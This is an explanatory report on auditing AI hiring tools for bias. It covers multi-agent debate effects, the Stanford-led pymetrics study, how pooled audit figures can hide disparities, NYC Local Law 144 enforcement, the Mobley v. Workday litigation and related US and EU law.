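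As with votes, the evidence is strongest for avoiding agents that share a bias. The experiments with stereotypes and with mixed models both support this.

Evidence on conformity is more mixed, because some models follow the majority and others resist it. The agents' instructions can matter more than the choice of model. For GPT-4.1 mini, changing the instructions from cooperation to competition lowered the success rate by 57.6 points when the agents represented opposing groups. An independent check looks promising, but the evidence comes from one small experiment with an artificial bias, and the check was much less effective when the judge was also biased.

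None of these studies removed an existing bias from one agent and measured whether the group became fairer. Madigan and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether debiasing methods for single models work in groups. The answer may depend on whether the corrected agent keeps its unbiased answer after the first exchange. If it switches to agree with two biased agents, the correction will make no difference to the decision.

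A developer can check for this by saving each agent's first and last answers. If the agents write their first answers independently, a majority vote on those answers shows what the system would have decided without discussion. Subtracting the gap between groups in that vote from the gap in the final decisions gives the discussion's effect on the gap. The developer should run the whole test several times, because a small change in one agent's first answer can send the discussion in another direction.

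## Checks on hiring systems in use

Nearly all the tests described so far are experiments that researchers set up. Comparing outcomes for real applicants requires the records of a system in use, which vendors rarely let outsiders see.

### Four million applications, one vendor

The Stanford-led study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, published in May 2026, had unusually good access to hiring data. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

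The pymetrics tool assessed applicants through 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. It did not read résumés and was not a language-model agent. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, which was 58% of applicants for the average position. The researchers count everyone else as rejected. They did not see the employers' final decisions, but an average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to review.

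The models never received an applicant's name, race or gender, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The researchers still found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions and against Asian applicants at 47. They counted a position only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
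|---|---|---|
| Share of tested positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Additional recommendations if the group had matched the most successful group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The most quoted figure, 26%, is therefore a share of applications, not of people. The study found adverse impact against women for 17 positions and against men for one. It has no results for age.

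Chance probably explains few of the racial disparities. The top group's rate is partly due to luck, which lowers the other groups' impact ratios. But the data included almost as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants, so chance should have affected both groups similarly, and Hispanic applicants faced adverse impact at only six positions.

The study does not show what caused the disparities. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that she guesses behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and people who have been poor may play it differently. Each model also learned from a client's current employees, who may not have been very diverse.

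Only 40% of applicants gave their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the disparities. It is also unclear how many of the positions fall under US law, since 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and 54% gave no country. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

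### Why the pooled figures looked fair

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined the results for all positions and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. The Stanford-led team got the same result when it pooled its data. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest rate was 90% of the highest.

Pooling can hide disparities because those in one job can cancel those in another. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for each of two jobs:

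| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, for White applicants |
| Financial analyst | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, for Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled rates are equal. Bana gives a similar example and says the study found roughly this pattern. In the published results, however, only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, which suggests a different main explanation. More often, pooling probably hid large disparities by averaging them with small ones from many other positions. If a system recommends 60 of 100 applicants from each group for each of nine jobs, but 60 of 100 White applicants and only 30 of 100 Black applicants for a tenth, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%,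 a ratio of 0.95.

Pooling jobs can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. For example, a system might recommend 80% of applicants of each race for one job and 20% for another. If 80 of 100 White applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled recommendation rates are 68% for White applicants and 32% for Black applicants.

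Testing each position separately means using smaller samples. The researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, because the others had too few applicants who had disclosed their race. A gap that occurs in every position may also be too small to detect in any one of them, so the pooled figures are still worth calculating.

Official audits of the same tool used pooled figures. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), by the auditing firm BABL AI, covers pymetrics' results for 2022, a year that the Stanford-led study also covers. The audit included only employers with a presence in New York City, but it combined all their jobs. It found impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and gave the tool a "PASS".

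That audit's figures are also not quite consistent. The table by race includes 161,030 White applicants, but only 152,744 of them appear in the table by race and gender. The published rates imply that almost none of the other 8,286 got a passing score, which is implausible when more than half of applicants passed overall. The same problem affects the other large groups. Leaving out the applicants missing from the second table would raise the ratio for Black applicants to about 0.94 and lower the ratio for Asian applicants to about 0.89, so the tool would still have passed.

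A later audit used data from 2024. This time Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the four large racial groups, and the lowest ratio was 0.914, for Asian applicants. In *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics concludes from these results that its assessments are fair, but pooled figures cannot support that conclusion for any particular job.

### When every employer says no

If many employers buy from one vendor, a person who does badly on that vendor's test may have no chance at any of them. The study found that 42 pymetrics models served more than one employer, so people who applied to two companies occasionally got the same score twice. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics reused each person's results for 330 days.

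Among people who applied to four positions, 10% (about 3,600 people) received no recommendation at all, compared with 4% (about 21 people) of the 522 who applied to exactly ten. The 4% figure has attracted more attention, though it represents far fewer people.

To judge whether these rates were high, the researchers calculated how often someone would fail everywhere if each decision were independent. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the expected share who fail at all $k$ positions is

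$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If every position rejected 42% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The researchers calculated their baseline from each position's own rejection rate instead of the average. For every number of applications, more people were rejected from every position they applied to than expected from this baseline.

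The baseline is weak because it gives every applicant for a position the same chance of being accepted. Suppose three employers decide independently, and half of all applicants have a 90% chance at each employer while the other half have a 10% chance. The average rejection rate is 50%, so the baseline predicts that all three employers will reject 12.5% of applicants. The true figure is 36.5%, even without a shared algorithm. Repeated rejection above the baseline may therefore come from a shared algorithm, real differences between applicants, or both.

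The researchers tried to rule out the second explanation by applying the baseline to the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, where employers mostly made separate decisions. The baseline fitted well; for example, it predicted that 33.3% of fictitious applicants who applied to four jobs would hear from nobody, and 28.9% did. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, so differences in quality could not have caused repeated rejection in that data. Real applicants differ in quality. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of it and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection, but not the one on adverse impact.

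They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person got recommendations from at least 52 models. The researchers then narrowed the choice to jobs that applicants with overlapping interests had applied for. A person would have to apply to 25 of these before the chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A recommendation only put an application in front of a human recruiter, so getting an interview would probably take more applications.

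Switching vendors might not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues had language models rate résumés, models from different companies tended to make similar errors.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law written specifically for automated hiring tools. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using such a tool to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

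NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, lists what an audit must cover at a minimum:

| Attribute | Must the audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Sex | Yes |
| Race and ethnicity | Yes |
| Combinations of sex with race and ethnicity | Yes |
| Age | No |
| Disability | No |
| Religion, sexual orientation and other attributes | No |

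A tool could reject every applicant over 40 and still meet the audit requirement. Both pymetrics audits list age among the attributes they did not analyze.

For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio from selection rates. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median, according to the copy of the rules in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

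The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a poor result, although other discrimination laws still apply. BABL AI's criteria don't set a minimum either, but they require the company to justify any ratio below 0.8.

Auditors must use records of real applicants unless there are too few for a statistically meaningful result. A paired test with invented applicants therefore can't normally replace the audit. The law also forbids auditors from guessing people's race or sex. They may combine data from several employers and different types of job, which can hide a disparity in one position. An employer can rely on such a combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time.

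The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. The law also doesn't apply when an employer searches a résumé bank for people who have not applied for a specific position. It might therefore cover the agent in the three-part hiring system described at the beginning, but not the retriever, which removes far more people than the agent does.

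### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025).

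*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. Complaining was also difficult. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline with 12 calls, operators sent only 3 to the right place.

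DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency enforcing the law agreed to adopt most of the state audit's recommendations. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main US court case about AI hiring tools is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and, he says, getting none. He alleges that Workday's tools disproportionately reject applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

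The age claims have advanced furthest. On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco gave preliminary approval for a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

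Two rulings followed in June 2026. Law360 reported that the first allowed Workday to withhold data from its own bias tests because attorney-client privilege protects them. A vendor may therefore have tested for the bias that plaintiffs allege without having to disclose the results.

In the second, on June 22, Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California law (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). Workday had argued that California law does not cover people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because the alleged conduct took place at the company's California headquarters, according to The American Bazaar. Lin has not yet decided whether to certify a class action, although some news reports said the ruling allowed one to go ahead. The plaintiffs asked for certification in September (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026, *Black Job Seekers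 Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*).

On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined. It adds that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

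The filings also show how hard it is to check such a system from outside. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday had turned over contained no ages. Comparing outcomes by age requires either applicants' ages or estimates based on details such as graduation dates.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Most people who join such a lawsuit are rejected applicants, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

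### Federal, state and European law

Private lawsuits have become more important because the US government is retreating from disparate impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the planned withdrawal of the EEOC's hiring guidelines go further. None of these actions repeals Title VII, so applicants can still sue under it.

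The EEOC was not very active on AI even before the order. It had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It did support Mobley earlier in his case, citing agency guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted.

Some states are moving the other way. Mills reports that a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers since October 1, 2026, from defending against discrimination claims by arguing that AI made the decision.

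Systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are classed as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, which places additional duties on vendors and employers. Most of these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

### What each kind of check can prove

The pymetrics and Workday cases show why outcome comparisons and paired tests are both needed. A paired test that changed applicants' names would have found nothing wrong at pymetrics, because its models never received names. Only a comparison of real outcomes could reveal that the games favored some groups.

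Adverse impact in outcome data may be enough to start a legal investigation, but not to decide a case. For instance, the Stanford-led researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller disparities, which often matters in such cases.

A paired test gives more direct evidence of disparate treatment, but it requires access to the system with its real settings. Rishi Bommasani, another of the Stanford-led researchers, told Smith that outsiders can rarely test hiring tools without buying them. To test Workday's tools, a tester would also need each employer's configuration, because a result for one employer may not hold for another.

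Vendors have the best access to both kinds of evidence, but they have an interest in the result. In 2025, researchers at Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, reported that its own matching model produced more equal outcomes across racial groups than general-purpose language models did. That may be true, but outsiders should be able to repeat the comparison before employers rely on it. The pymetrics data show that a vendor's figures can be correct and still leave out the most important comparison. The Stanford-led team discovered this only because pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

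Neither method shows whether a screening tool picks better workers. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. For example, an employer might interview 50 random applicants the tool had rejected and 50 it had recommended, without telling the interviewers which were which. If 20 of the rejected applicants and 22 of the recommended ones did well, the tool would be adding little, and the employer would find it hard to justify any racial disparity it had caused.
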